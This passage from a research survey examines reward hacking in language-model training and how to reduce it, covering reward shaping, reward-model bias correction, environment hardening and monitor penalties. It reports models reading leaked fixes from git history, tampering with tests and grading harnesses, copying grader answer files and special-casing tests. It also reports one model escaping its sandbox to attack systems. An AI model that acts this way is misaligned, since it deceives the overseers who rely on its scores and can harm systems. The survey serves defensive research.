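*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "proxy point" for the reward value above which further increases lower true quality. Gao and colleagues' curves show the same peak in terms of KL divergence. Measuring it on the reward's own scale helps when a developer combines several rewards that peak at different times.

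They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write the next line in everyday conversations from the DailyDialog data set. One reward, METEOR, measures how closely the words match a human reply, allowing for synonyms. The other uses a classifier to check whether the reply has the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. As ground truth, they used the average of several other automatic measures of the quality and variety of the wording.

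When they trained on either reward alone, without a KL penalty, the ground-truth score rose and then fell. They fitted a smooth surface to the scores from all these runs, and its highest point lay at a different pair of values from the two separate proxy points.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Let x and y be the two rewards, and let true quality be x + y − (x² + y² + xy)/2. Because of the xy term, overdoing one reward does more harm when the other is also high. When either reward is zero, quality peaks with the other at 1. But raising both to 1 gives a quality of only 0.5, the same as raising one alone. The best pair is x = y = 2/3, which gives 0.67.

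### Turning proxy points into constraints

The constrained problem is

maximize v₀(π) subject to vᵢ(π) ≥ θᵢ for every reward i

where vᵢ(π) is the policy's average for reward i and θᵢ is that reward's proxy point. In the two most successful versions, v₀ is the negative of the KL divergence. The policy should therefore stay as close as it can to the starting model while bringing each reward up to its proxy point.

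Training solves this through a function called the Lagrangian:

L(π, μ) = v₀(π) + Σ μᵢ(vᵢ(π) − θᵢ), with every μᵢ ≥ 0

It adjusts the policy to raise L and the multipliers μᵢ to lower it. Each multiplier acts as a weight on its reward. While a reward is below its proxy point, the bracket is negative, so increasing the weight lowers L. Once the reward passes its proxy point, the weight falls, eventually to zero. With a proxy point of 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, an average reward of 0.3 would add 0.02 to the weight at each update, and an average of 0.6 would subtract 0.01.

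A weight of zero no longer rewards further gains, but optimizing a correlated reward may still push the policy past the proxy point. Requiring the reward to be exactly at the proxy point, rather than at least there, solves this because the weight can then become negative, which penalizes overshooting.

Moskovitz and colleagues compared five methods.

| Method | Aim of training | Result |
|---|---|---|
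| PPO | Highest weighted sum of rewards, with a limit on KL divergence | Lower quality than the best two |
| PPO-SAT | Smallest weighted distance from the proxy points | Lower quality than the best two |
| All-PPO | Highest weighted sum, with each reward at or below its proxy point | Limits held, but training was less stable and quality lower |
| μ-PPO | Smallest KL divergence, with each reward at or above its proxy point | Second best, though the intent reward overshot |
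| ξ-PPO | Smallest KL divergence, with each reward exactly at its proxy point | Slightly ahead at the end of training |

The comparison was fair in the number of trial runs, since the methods with fixed weights got ten to choose those weights, as many as it took to find the proxy points. ξ-PPO also held up better than PPO when training lasted three times as long.

The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10% too low made quality rise faster at first but level off at a lower value, and setting them 10% too high led to overoptimization. Proxy points found jointly also worked better than the two found separately.

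To avoid the trial runs, the same study adjusted the thresholds during a single, longer run. The Nelder-Mead search method tried a set of thresholds, checked the ground-truth score and moved towards better ones. This saved a lot of computation and gave good results, although one search settled on a pair of thresholds that was only locally best. The method still had to query the ground truth repeatedly, as early stopping does.

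This is good evidence that weights which change during training can work better than fixed ones, but weak evidence about reward hacking in large models. Both rewards compared the model's reply with a known human reply, which most chatbot training lacks. The range of sensible thresholds was small, so the search had a fair chance of starting near a good pair. With ten rewards, it would have much more to explore. The same automatic measures were used to choose the thresholds and evaluate the results, so any flaw in them would have gone unnoticed.

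A constraint also applies only to the average reward. A policy could meet a target of 0.5 by hacking the reward on half its prompts for a score of 1 and scoring 0 on the rest. Even if every response scored 0.5, a stronger policy might reach that score differently than GPT-2 did, and the old proxy point would then no longer mark where quality starts to fall.

### Flattening high scores

Reshaping the reward avoids the search for thresholds. It applies one formula to every score, so that each extra point above some level is worth less than the last. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use

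u = log σ(r − r_ref), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* uses σ(r − r_ref) as the reward, without the logarithm, and calls the method preference as reward (PAR). Here r is the response's score and r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference.

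The table shows how much one more point from the reward model is worth to the policy.

| Lead over the reference before the extra point | Raw score | Log-sigmoid | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

When a response scores far above the reference, both formulas add almost no reward for a higher score. Below the reference, the log-sigmoid passes on nearly all of any increase in score, so training concentrates on the worst responses. PAR's reward rises fastest near the reference, where the policy usually starts.

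Flattening weakens the incentive to hack because extreme scores no longer dominate. If one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, training on raw scores with a KL penalty weight of 1 multiplies the second response's probability, relative to the first's, by about 10, while training with the log-sigmoid multiplies it by 1.01. The smaller factor is much more sensible because a reward model can barely distinguish between responses this good.

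Suppose that honest answers score 4 points above the reference, and that a hack the model initially produces 0.09% of the time scores 8 points above it. At the KL weight of 0.005 used in PAR's main experiments, the best policy for raw scores would hack practically every time. With PAR, the hack's reward is only 0.018 higher than an honest answer's, so the best policy would hack about 3% of the time.

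But flattening the reward never changes which response ranks first. If honest answers only matched the reference, the hack would earn 0.5 more with PAR, and the best policy would again almost always hack. The method protects against hacking on prompts that the policy can already answer well, but on other prompts a hack may still be the only way to earn a high reward.

The reference has to suit the prompt, because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found that the log-sigmoid without a reference did worse than raw scores. For helpfulness, their reference was an estimate of the score that 85% of the starting model's responses would fall below. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference.

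In experiments with a small PaLM 2 policy, the log-sigmoid gave higher win rates than raw scores at every KL divergence. Two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling the user to consult a professional, became much more common with raw scores, and the log-sigmoid substantially reduced both.

The log-sigmoid is also a principled way to combine rewards. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores add up to the same total, because the second response's high harmlessness score makes up for its low helpfulness score. Adding the log-sigmoids of the scores instead is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 81% for the first response and 45% for the second. Multiplying them assumes that the two judgments are independent given the prompt and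 response.

### How well flattening works

PAR did best in the comparison that also provided some evidence for WARM. The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, after one pass through the training data. Win rates are against the starting model and adjusted for length, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

| Reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 |
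| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping probably failed because its limits rose along with the policy's scores. The raw-score baseline seems unusually fragile, with a win rate of 0.1%. Its KL penalty was weak, and in a separate test in the same study, raising the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate without any reshaping of the reward. Part of PAR's advantage might disappear against a baseline with a well-tuned penalty.

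During a second pass through the data, the win rates for WARM and the rescaled reward fell, while PAR's stayed high. PAR mainly lengthened the period in which training could safely be stopped, and did little to raise the best win rate a run could reach. Its benefit also depended on the model and the algorithm. With PPO, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed on raw scores but not with PAR, while Qwen3 4B was stable either way. With GRPO, Llama's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% on raw scores and still fell to about 62% with PAR. The study's explanation for the weaker effect is that GRPO has no critic, a second network that predicts rewards and can be destabilized by extreme scores. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which may widen the differences that PAR flattened.

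PAR keeps rewarding higher scores past the point where they become unreliable. The reward model's implied preferences matched DeepSeek-V3's judgments fairly well up to a probability of about 0.8, or a lead of 1.4 points. At that lead, an extra point still increases PAR's reward at 64% of its maximum rate. A developer who wanted to stop rewarding higher scores there would need to add a constraint.

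### Taking length out of the reward

Targets and flattening treat all reward the same way, regardless of what earned it. If developers know that a reward model overrates length, they can try to remove that preference directly. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Training fits their sum to human preferences, pushes the length output to correlate with the number of tokens, and discourages that correlation in the quality output. The developer then discards the length output and trains the policy on the quality output alone.

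With a seven-billion-parameter reward model, ODIN cut the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. GPT-4 rated policies trained with ODIN higher than ordinary policies whose responses were the same length, and eight student raters agreed. A simple penalty on length also helped, but less.

ODIN's correction for length was less complete than the correlation suggests. When people preferred the shorter of two responses, the ordinary reward model agreed with them 39.3% of the time and ODIN agreed 45.4% of the time, so ODIN still usually chose the longer response in these pairs. When people preferred the longer response, ODIN agreed with them 82.4% of the time. The correlation across all prompts can be close to zero even if the longer response to each prompt usually gets the higher reward.

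ODIN also failed badly in the PAR comparison, which used different data and a smaller model. Its policy had a win rate of zero and wrote the longest responses, about four times as long as the starting model's. Long responses can evidently return during training even when the reward model shows almost no sign of favouring them beforehand. The original ODIN experiments measured hacking only by length and left other kinds for future work, so they can't show whether hacking shifted to those other kinds. Such a shift may also have happened when Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, because the penalty did not stop overoptimization.

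### Filtering out irrelevant features

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, tried to remove misleading features without naming them. Their reward model first compresses each response into a short list of numbers, S, with some random noise added, and then computes the score from S alone. Training maximizes

I(S; Y) − c · I(X; S | Y)

where X is the text, Y is the human preference and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards S for predicting preferences. The second charges for any other information about the text, at a price c. Features that don't help predict preferences should therefore drop out.

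In simulations with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, the gold reward kept rising with InfoRM but fell with an ordinary reward model, even after the researchers reversed 25% of the preferences. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter policy on human preferences and had GPT-4 compare its responses with those of policies trained in other ways.

| Opponent's reward | Helpfulness: wins / losses | Harmlessness: wins / losses | AlpacaFarm: wins / losses |
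|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 54.5% / 12.0% | 54.2% / 13.3% | 45.1% / 23.5% |
| Ordinary model with KL penalty | 49.0% / 19.5% | 44.3% / 11.4% | 38.5% / 26.3% |
| Ensemble | 43.1% / 23.8% | 49.3% / 15.9% | 37.3% / 24.9% |
| WARM | 41.1% / 25.5% | 49.3% / 12.2% | 30.3% / 29.2% |

InfoRM performed about as well as WARM on AlpacaFarm, whose prompts came from outside the training data. Combining the two methods beat WARM alone on all three sets.

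InfoRM also provides a warning sign of overoptimization. After heavy optimization, many responses were far from the starting model's responses in the compressed space, including most of those that GPT-4 judged to be overoptimized. A later project used a detector based on this idea to decide when to stop training. The detector takes some time to register a problem, and it works only with a reward model that compresses responses in this way.

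The method is better suited to random errors than to consistent biases. If raters tend to choose longer answers, length helps predict their choices, so the formula favors a reward model that retains information about length. The win rates can't rule out this kind of hacking, because GPT-4 may share the raters' biases.

### Biases that remain in strong reward models

After several years of such corrections, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found biases in all five open reward models it tested, four of which were among the strongest available.

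A test for length bias used school mathematics problems to compare an incorrect answer with a correct one in both a short and a long version. The oldest reward model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected the training data to remove that preference, had the opposite bias and often scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Sycophancy was a bigger problem, with reward models favoring a user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Scores also correlated with how closely a response resembled the style of particular language models. The correlation averaged only about 0.1, but for individual models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction.

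Fein and colleagues then tried a simple correction. They averaged the reward model's internal activity over examples with a feature and over examples without it, and took the difference as the feature's direction. Removing the activity along this direction reduced the biases for length and certainty and, in some models, a bias for an answer's position in a list. Average accuracy on a standard benchmark fell by less than a percentage point.

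The correction did not work for sycophancy, because agreeing with a user who is wrong looked too much like agreeing with one who is right. It could not reduce one without reducing the other or causing some other harm. Even for certainty, the best strength for the correction varied. At full strength, it doubled the link between confidence and correctness in one reward model and cut that link by more than half in another.

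*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) had more success against sycophancy with a reward model built from readable criteria, each with its own weight. The reward model was trained on preferences that followed Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy, but it still learned a positive weight for sycophancy. Penalizing that weight made the trained policies depend less on whether the user liked a text when rating it, including for types of text left out of training. A separate weight evidently helps, but developers can adjust it only if they have included the bias among the criteria.

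### Where the optimization goes next

The clearest evidence that a correction can shift hacking from one bias to another comes from *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO against one of the strong reward models and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. The results below are averages over four runs at each setting.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
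|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

The penalty shortened the responses, but the policy became more confident and less accurate. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so RLHF alone did not cause the change. Confidence probably rose because expressing doubt takes extra words, which the penalty discourages, and reward models already give confident answers higher scores. Some of the lost accuracy may come from writing less. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice benchmark would have missed the problem.

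Sycophancy did not change significantly in this experiment, though it could in others. Across eight language models answering people who described a personal conflict in which they were at fault, responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, so a length penalty could reward taking the person's side.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably determine whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. The same corrected reward model can improve one starting policy and make another worse, because training leads them to different responses.

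A published length correction provides a practical example. Across all prompts, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But within individual prompts, the four strongest reward models ended up favouring short answers, and for three of them this bias was stronger than whatever length bias they had before. In the same tests, the correction from *One Bias After Another* improved results with four of the five reward models.

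Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without strengthening another. Twelve reported better responses after optimization but did not track the other biases. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing at least two different starting policies against the corrected reward, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the new responses. These measurements would still not show a developer whether the correction had affected biases missing from the list.

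## Does removing the loopholes from training environments work?

Environment hardening removes loopholes in a training task and its verifier that a policy could exploit. Correcting one bias in a reward model can strengthen another, but in RLVR the reward comes from a program, so a developer who finds a loophole can often close it completely. In *Steering RL Training*, for instance, closing the run_tests() loophole prevented nearly all of the hacking.

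Finding all the loopholes is the hard part. A reward model only scores a response, but a coding agent runs commands on a computer, where it may be able to access the verifier, the verifier's tests or even the answer.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes how the team builds its coding tasks. The team starts with a change that fixed a reported issue in a real GitHub project. It separates the fix from the accompanying tests, restores the faulty code, and adds a script that runs the tests. The tests must fail on the faulty code and pass on the fixed code. The agent receives the issue and the faulty code, and earns a reward if its own fix passes. Because the original fix is already public, developers can easily leave a copy where the agent will find it.

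This happened with SWE-bench, a widely used set of such tasks. Its official software images still contained the commits (saved changes) that fixed each issue. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from Xiaomi, describes an experiment in which Qwen3-32B trained on uncleaned images and tended to earn its rewards by looking up these commits. The model in *Maco-RL* (2026), a project that trains agents on many kinds of task, used a history command to find the fix for one task, copied working code from a leftover build folder in another, and recovered the missing code from a parallel source folder in a third.

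### Closing the known loopholes

Developers now have a standard set of fixes, each with its own weakness.

| Loophole | Fix | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes code that suits only the tests it can see | Hide some tests | Weak hidden tests also accept wrong programs |
| The agent edits the tests or the grading script | Keep them out of reach, or restore them before grading | The submitted code can interfere with the tests when it runs |
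| The project's history or leftover files contain the answer | Delete later commits, build files and spare copies | The agent may download them again |
| The answer is online | Cut off network access | Some tasks need downloads or online documentation |
| The tests accept wrong programs | Add more tests | The new tests may reject correct programs |
| The task is unclear or impossible | Remove it from training | The filter can miss bad tasks or discard good ones |

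The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) shows how one fix can lead to another hack. Future commits were a known leak, but later in training, agents found new ways to hack by reconnecting the local project to GitHub or downloading its history with other tools. The developers considered it unreasonable to cut off the network completely, because agents need it to install packages and read documentation. Instead, they blocked any command that contained both a link to the project and a network keyword such as "git" or "curl", and told the agent that the action was prohibited. They inspected the agents' attempts by hand and found that this had effectively eliminated the hacking. However, because the rule depends on the wording of a command, it may miss an agent that puts the link in a file first.

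*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how hardening environments affects the behaviour of finished models. The models worked on multi-step tasks, such as analysing logs and building data pipelines, with shortcuts available. Simple hardening lowered the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log for certain records, but it found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them. When Thaman removed access to that file, o3 solved the task honestly.

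That result is encouraging, but the models were no longer being trained. A model in training gets many more attempts, and the reward reinforces any new exploit it finds.

### Searching for loopholes automatically

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to find loopholes before a policy does. The method first moves the verifier to a separate environment and copies over only the files that the task asks the agent to produce. One language model, which can see the verifier's code, then tries to cheat, and another repairs any weakness it exploits. Each repair must pass a review, the repaired verifier must accept known correct solutions, and a fresh agent must be able to solve the task. The cycle then repeats on the repaired task.

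The table shows the results on 102 command-line tasks. Weaker models hardened the tasks, and the stronger Claude Opus 5 made the final attacks.

| Version of the tasks | Successful attacks, verifier hidden | Successful attacks, verifier visible | Success when solving normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separate verifier | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Separate verifier and up to 15 rounds of repair | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
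| The same, without checks on the repairs | 7.5% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

Hardening made cheating much more difficult for an attacker that couldn't see the verifier. Opus 5 still succeeded in most attempts when it could see the verifier's code. Training may fall somewhere between these cases, because a policy that never sees the verifier can still learn from its rewards what the verifier doesn't check.

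The last row shows the results without checks on the repairs. Attacks succeeded slightly less often, but the success rate of normal attempts fell by 20 percentage points. In training, such repairs would withhold rewards from many correct solutions.

One task, fixing a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, shows why a single repair is rarely enough. At first the attacker could submit its own tests in place of the real ones. After the repair model blocked this, the attacker replaced a comparison function from another library with one that did nothing. The repair model wrote a new comparison function, and the attacker overwrote that too. Later attacks made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the program early. Opus 5 failed in all three attempts on the final version.

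Zeng and colleagues have not yet trained a policy on the hardened tasks, so their experiments show that the tasks are harder to attack, but not how much less a policy trained on them would learn to hack.

### Shortcuts that remain after hardening

The Qwen team examined training on an environment it had hardened by removing later commits from the projects' histories and disabling network access for tasks that didn't need it. An automated review then checked attempts by a model called Qwen-Turbo for seven suspicious behaviours. On average, 59.99% of all attempts passed. *The Verification Horizon* reports how often each behaviour occurred and how often the attempts that included it passed.

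| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate | Difference from average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% | −3.44 |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.69% | 47.29% | −12.70 |
| Tampering with the evaluation harness (the grading system) | 8.25% | 41.47% | −18.52 |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | −8.37 |
| Writing a fix to suit the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% | −3.60 |
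| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.32% | 72.34% | +12.35 |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% | +1.70 |

The team distinguishes between leaks built into the environment, which account for the first five behaviours, and shortcuts that the agent seeks out, which account for the last two. Developers can remove a leak, such as a commit left in the project's history, before training starts. The team argues that hardening the initial environment can't fully eliminate the shortcuts, because they depend on how the agent looks for information.

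This distinction is useful but not absolute. An agent with no network access can't look up a fix online. The remaining shortcuts exist partly because the network was left on for tasks that need it.

Most of the known leaks were no longer associated with success, which the team interprets as a sign that hardening had reduced their advantage. But a behaviour with a below-average pass rate may still help agents pass, because they may cheat mainly on tasks they can't solve. Suppose a policy makes 680 attempts at easy tasks, never tampers and passes 80% of them. It also makes 320 attempts at hard tasks and tampers in 80 of them. It passes 40% of the attempts with tampering and 10% of the other 240. Overall, 60% of attempts pass, while the 8% that involve tampering have a pass rate 20 points below average. These figures are close to the real ones for harness tampering, yet in this example tampering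 makes success on a hard task four times as likely. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so it would reinforce the tampering. Comparing pass rates with and without the behaviour within each task would show whether this was happening.

The same caution applies to retrieved solutions, which may have been more common on easy tasks. If the passes did depend on retrieval, about 5% of all rewarded attempts relied on an existing solution. Training can increase this small share, so the team added a monitor that penalizes such behaviour during training.

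### Filtering out badly specified tasks

If a task can't be solved honestly, hacking is the only way to earn its reward. *The Verification Horizon* describes tasks whose instructions were only a few words long or referred to private discussions the agent couldn't read. Other tasks had tests that checked something unrelated to the instructions or required the agent to reproduce a spelling mistake.

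The Qwen team built an automated judge to find these tasks. The judge explores the code, runs commands and reads the tests, then decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. The team compared its decisions with human labels using the F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's positive labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Given example judgments and the original fix, the judge scored 91% on clarity and 81% on whether the tests matched the instructions. Mismatches are harder to spot because the judge has to work out what the tests check.

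Tasks that another Qwen model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it usually solved. A developer who assumes that unsolved tasks are just difficult and trains on them for longer may increase the policy's incentive to cheat.

Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two sets of coding problems and made little difference on a third. Filtering could plausibly reduce hacking too, but the comparison measured only coding ability.

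### Checking whether a repair worked

Many wrong programs pass their tests without any tampering. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench meant to be more reliable. Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write code changes that passed the tests without fixing the issue. Rajan compared each passing change with the original fix, mostly by running both on the same inputs, and called a task hackable if the two behaved differently.

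By this measure, 22.4% of the tasks were hackable. One change returned the exact text a test expected. Another checked which function had called it and behaved differently only for the relevant tests. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 could hack 57.8% of the tasks, so a task that looks secure today may be hackable by next year's model.

These figures probably overstate the risk in training. The attackers saw part of the original fix, and Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0% without it. A change can also differ from the original fix and still be correct. Counting only differences on inputs described in the issue lowered the rates to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 when it saw part of the fix.

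Rajan then asked a language model to write new tests that would block the exploits, and a language-model judge to decide whether they did. Such a test is useful only if the original fix passes it and the exploit fails it. In one run, 105 of the new tests gave a clear result on the original fix, and the fix failed 65 of them (61.9%). Some of these tests had simple mistakes, such as a wrong import path, and others required the opposite of the program's documented behaviour.

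The judge was unreliable. Over four runs, it decided 92 times that a test blocked an exploit. Of the 61 verdicts that could be checked by running the tests, 30 were wrong. In 14 of these cases the test rejected the original fix, and in 16 it accepted both the fix and the exploit. In the run that gives the cleanest comparison, the judge rated 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but only 1 was.

Eight tasks are too few to estimate a general success rate for repairs, but the result does show that developers should run each new test on both programs instead of relying on a model's opinion. Repairs worked much better with this check in place. Rajan identified 324 wrong fixes that had passed their tests in the examples used to train an open coding model. For 290 of them, a model wrote a new test that the correct fix passed and the wrong one failed. Language models decided which fixes were wrong,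 so the count of 324 is less certain than the test results.

### Does a leaky test suite harm the policy?

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether training with better tests produces a better model, and Zhang registered the main analysis in advance. Zhang used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 short programming tasks from MBPP. One version earned its reward from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from a separate set of about 105 per task. Everything else was the same, and Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

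The model trained with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training than the model trained with more tests. On 292 new tasks, scored with the larger test suites, the model trained with more tests did only 0.20 points better (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). Zhang had decided beforehand to accept a loss of less than 1.5 points. The leaky original tests had inflated the training score but caused no detectable loss of ability. Two other small models gave broadly similar results.

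The policy also didn't learn to exploit the weak tests more over time. About 15% of rewarded programs failed the larger test suite, and this share stayed roughly constant over 400 training steps. The starting models already made the same kinds of mistakes, and training with the weak tests didn't correct them. Zhang also found no increase in the share in 800-step runs with the other two models, though for one of them the data couldn't rule out a modest increase.

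This null result is consistent with the run_tests() experiment, because overwriting run_tests() works on every task, while the mistakes that MBPP's tests accept differ from task to task. Small models working on short problems may also be unable to find the exploits available to a stronger agent. For these models, fixing accidental gaps in the tests mainly makes the training score more accurate.

Zhang examined 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the larger test suite and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. Many of the others failed because a test was mistaken, used an invalid input or required an arbitrary convention. Adding tests can therefore penalize correct programs while reducing rewards for wrong ones.

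Developers can at least identify which tasks to check first. Before training, Zhang drew 16 solutions per task from the starting model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. That count closely predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80). Eighteen of the 250 tasks accounted for about half of the rewarded programs that failed the larger suite, though some of those tasks had faulty extra tests.

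### The cost of hardening

Hardening removes the hacks that developers know about, but each environment needs its own work. According to Rajan, the developers of SWE-bench Pro V2, another set of coding tasks, repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. This took 404 engineer-hours, or about 50 minutes for each of the 480. Rajan then tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 100 of the remaining tasks, giving it two attempts at each, one with the tests in view and one without. The model found a hack for 23 of them. One of its programs was supposed to rewrite any database query, but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

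A large developer has to keep removing loopholes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company undid three days of training on its model Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had started writing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one, and adding unnecessary caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

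By spring, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month, rebuilt the underlying system and required a new review of every repaired environment. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and configuration errors, and returned them to use only after fixing them. Even then, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and some faulty environments went undetected.

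Anthropic thinks this work prevented more serious misbehaviour. Its evidence is a model it trained on 80 environments known to be hackable. In simulated tests, that model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that training on many hackable environments can cause serious harm, but not how much harm the faulty environments would have done in an ordinary training mix. The benefit of the month-long repair therefore remains uncertain.

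## Does detecting hacks and penalizing them work?

Hardening leaves some shortcuts open, either because nobody has found them or because closing them would make honest work impossible. To address these, developers can run a detector, often called a monitor, on every attempt during training and treat flagged attempts differently. The detector may be a set of rules, a language model acting as a judge, or a probe, which is a small classifier run on the policy's internal activations.

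### Penalties and screening

A penalty lowers the reward of a flagged attempt. Screening drops the attempt from the update, so training learns nothing from it.

The difference matters because GRPO also discourages attempts that score below their group's average. Suppose a program earns 0.5 points for running and 3 more for passing its tests. In a group of eight attempts at one problem, one is correct, five are wrong and two are hacks that pass the tests. A perfect detector flags both hacks. The table shows how far each kind of attempt scores above or below the group's average.

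| Treatment | Correct solution | Wrong solution | Hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.9 | −1.1 | +1.9 |
| Penalty of 3 points | +2.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Screening | +2.5 | −0.5 | No effect |

Penalizing detected hacks makes them less likely, while screening them out only stops the update from reinforcing them. Screening does less harm when the detector is wrong, because a legitimate solution flagged by mistake has no effect on the update instead of being penalized.

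### Results with a perfect detector

*Steering RL Training* compared the two treatments on the run_tests() loophole. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode for 200 steps, with three random seeds per treatment. The penalty equalled the reward for a correct solution. Without treatment, the hack rate was about 79%.

The researchers had the real tests, so they could build a detector that never made a mistake. With it, the hacking rate was about 0% under penalties and 0.9% under screening. Both treatments also led to better coding accuracy than training with the loophole closed. This surprised the researchers, who could not explain it.

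Screening let some hacking through because the detector flagged an attempt only if it overwrote run_tests() and its solution was wrong. Correct solutions that also overwrote the function stayed in the update with their full reward, so training kept reinforcing overwriting. When the policy overwrote the function on a problem it could not solve, the result was a hack. The penalty applied to the same attempts as screening, but it actively discouraged them, which also discouraged overwriting in general.

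The leak was more serious than 0.9% suggests. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) extended their earlier experiment to ten seeds and 400 steps in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. Even with perfect screening, hacking broke out in four of the ten runs. If the true rate is 40%, three runs would all stay free of hacking about 22% of the time, so the earlier result may have been luck. Its shorter training may also have hidden the problem.

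### Detectors that make mistakes

*Steering RL Training* also tested four imperfect detectors. Two were simulated by randomly reversing the perfect detector's verdicts, so that one was right 90% of the time and the other 70%. The remaining two were a probe and a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5.

The probe was only about 80% accurate during penalty training, yet none of those three runs learned to hack. The simulated detector with 90% accuracy did worse: one of its three runs learned to hack, and the average hack rate was 15%. The judge was right only about half the time, but it caught 85 to 95% of the hacks, so most of its mistakes were false alarms. Penalties based on the judge still gave some protection. With screening, one of the three probe runs and two of the three judge runs learned to hack.

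Most runs either had almost no hacking or reached a hack rate of 40 to 60%. The rate exceeded 20% in four of the 15 screening runs and one of the 15 penalty runs. The average can therefore mislead, since the 15% above is roughly what one run at 45% and two runs with no hacking would give. A developer who trains a single model will usually get either very little hacking or a lot.

Breakouts happen because hacking reinforces itself once it pays. With the rewards above, a penalty of 3 points and a detector that catches 90% of hacks, a hack earns on average

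0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

A wrong solution earns 0.5, so hacking is still worthwhile on a problem the policy cannot solve. For hacking to earn less on average than a wrong answer, the penalty must exceed 3 divided by the share of hacks the detector catches, or about 3.3 points if it catches 90% and 6 points if it catches half.

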